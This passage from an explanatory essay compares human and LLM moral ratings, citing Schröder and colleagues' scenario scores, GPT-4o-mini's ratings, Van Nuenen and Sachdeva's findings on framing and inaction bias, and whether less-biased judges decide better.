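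### What feelings get wrong

All these tests use people's judgements as a standard, at least indirectly, and people's feelings can mislead them. In Schröder and colleagues' ratings, for example, people on average rated eating pizza off a corpse (−2.82) as slightly worse than executing surrendering enemy troops (−2.49). The difference is small and could be chance, but if disgust contributed to it, disgust made the judgement worse. People also rated the false rumour that a colleague used to be a sex worker (−3.14) as clearly worse than the executions. They may have found it easier to sympathise with the colleague than with enemy soldiers.

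GPT-4o-mini rated the executions as worse than the rumour, which seems right. But it also gave the pizza and the executions the same score, −4, so its lack of squeamishness did not produce sensible ratings for both.

Cats and rats are a harder case. People thought it wrong to set traps to kill stray cats (−2.78) but on balance good to set them for rats (1.24). The model's ratings were negative for both, though less so for rats (−1.59). Schröder and colleagues count this as a failure to capture a meaningful distinction. Rats spread disease, which is a reason to treat them differently, but people's ratings probably also reflect their fondness for cats, and a trapped rat may suffer as much as a trapped cat.

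A model without feelings can still be biased. The models in Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study were swayed by how narrators presented themselves, blaming them more when the post mentioned that other people blamed them, and often also when they insisted they had done nothing wrong. People share the preference for doing nothing, and chatbot training made it stronger in models.

A judge with fewer human biases would also not necessarily be a better one. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out that people rely on biases and rules of thumb that often work. Sympathy for whoever is in front of us is unfair when a hospital has to allocate a transplant among patients, most of whom the doctor has never met, but it is usually a good guide for a nurse deciding whether to stop and clean up a patient in the corridor.
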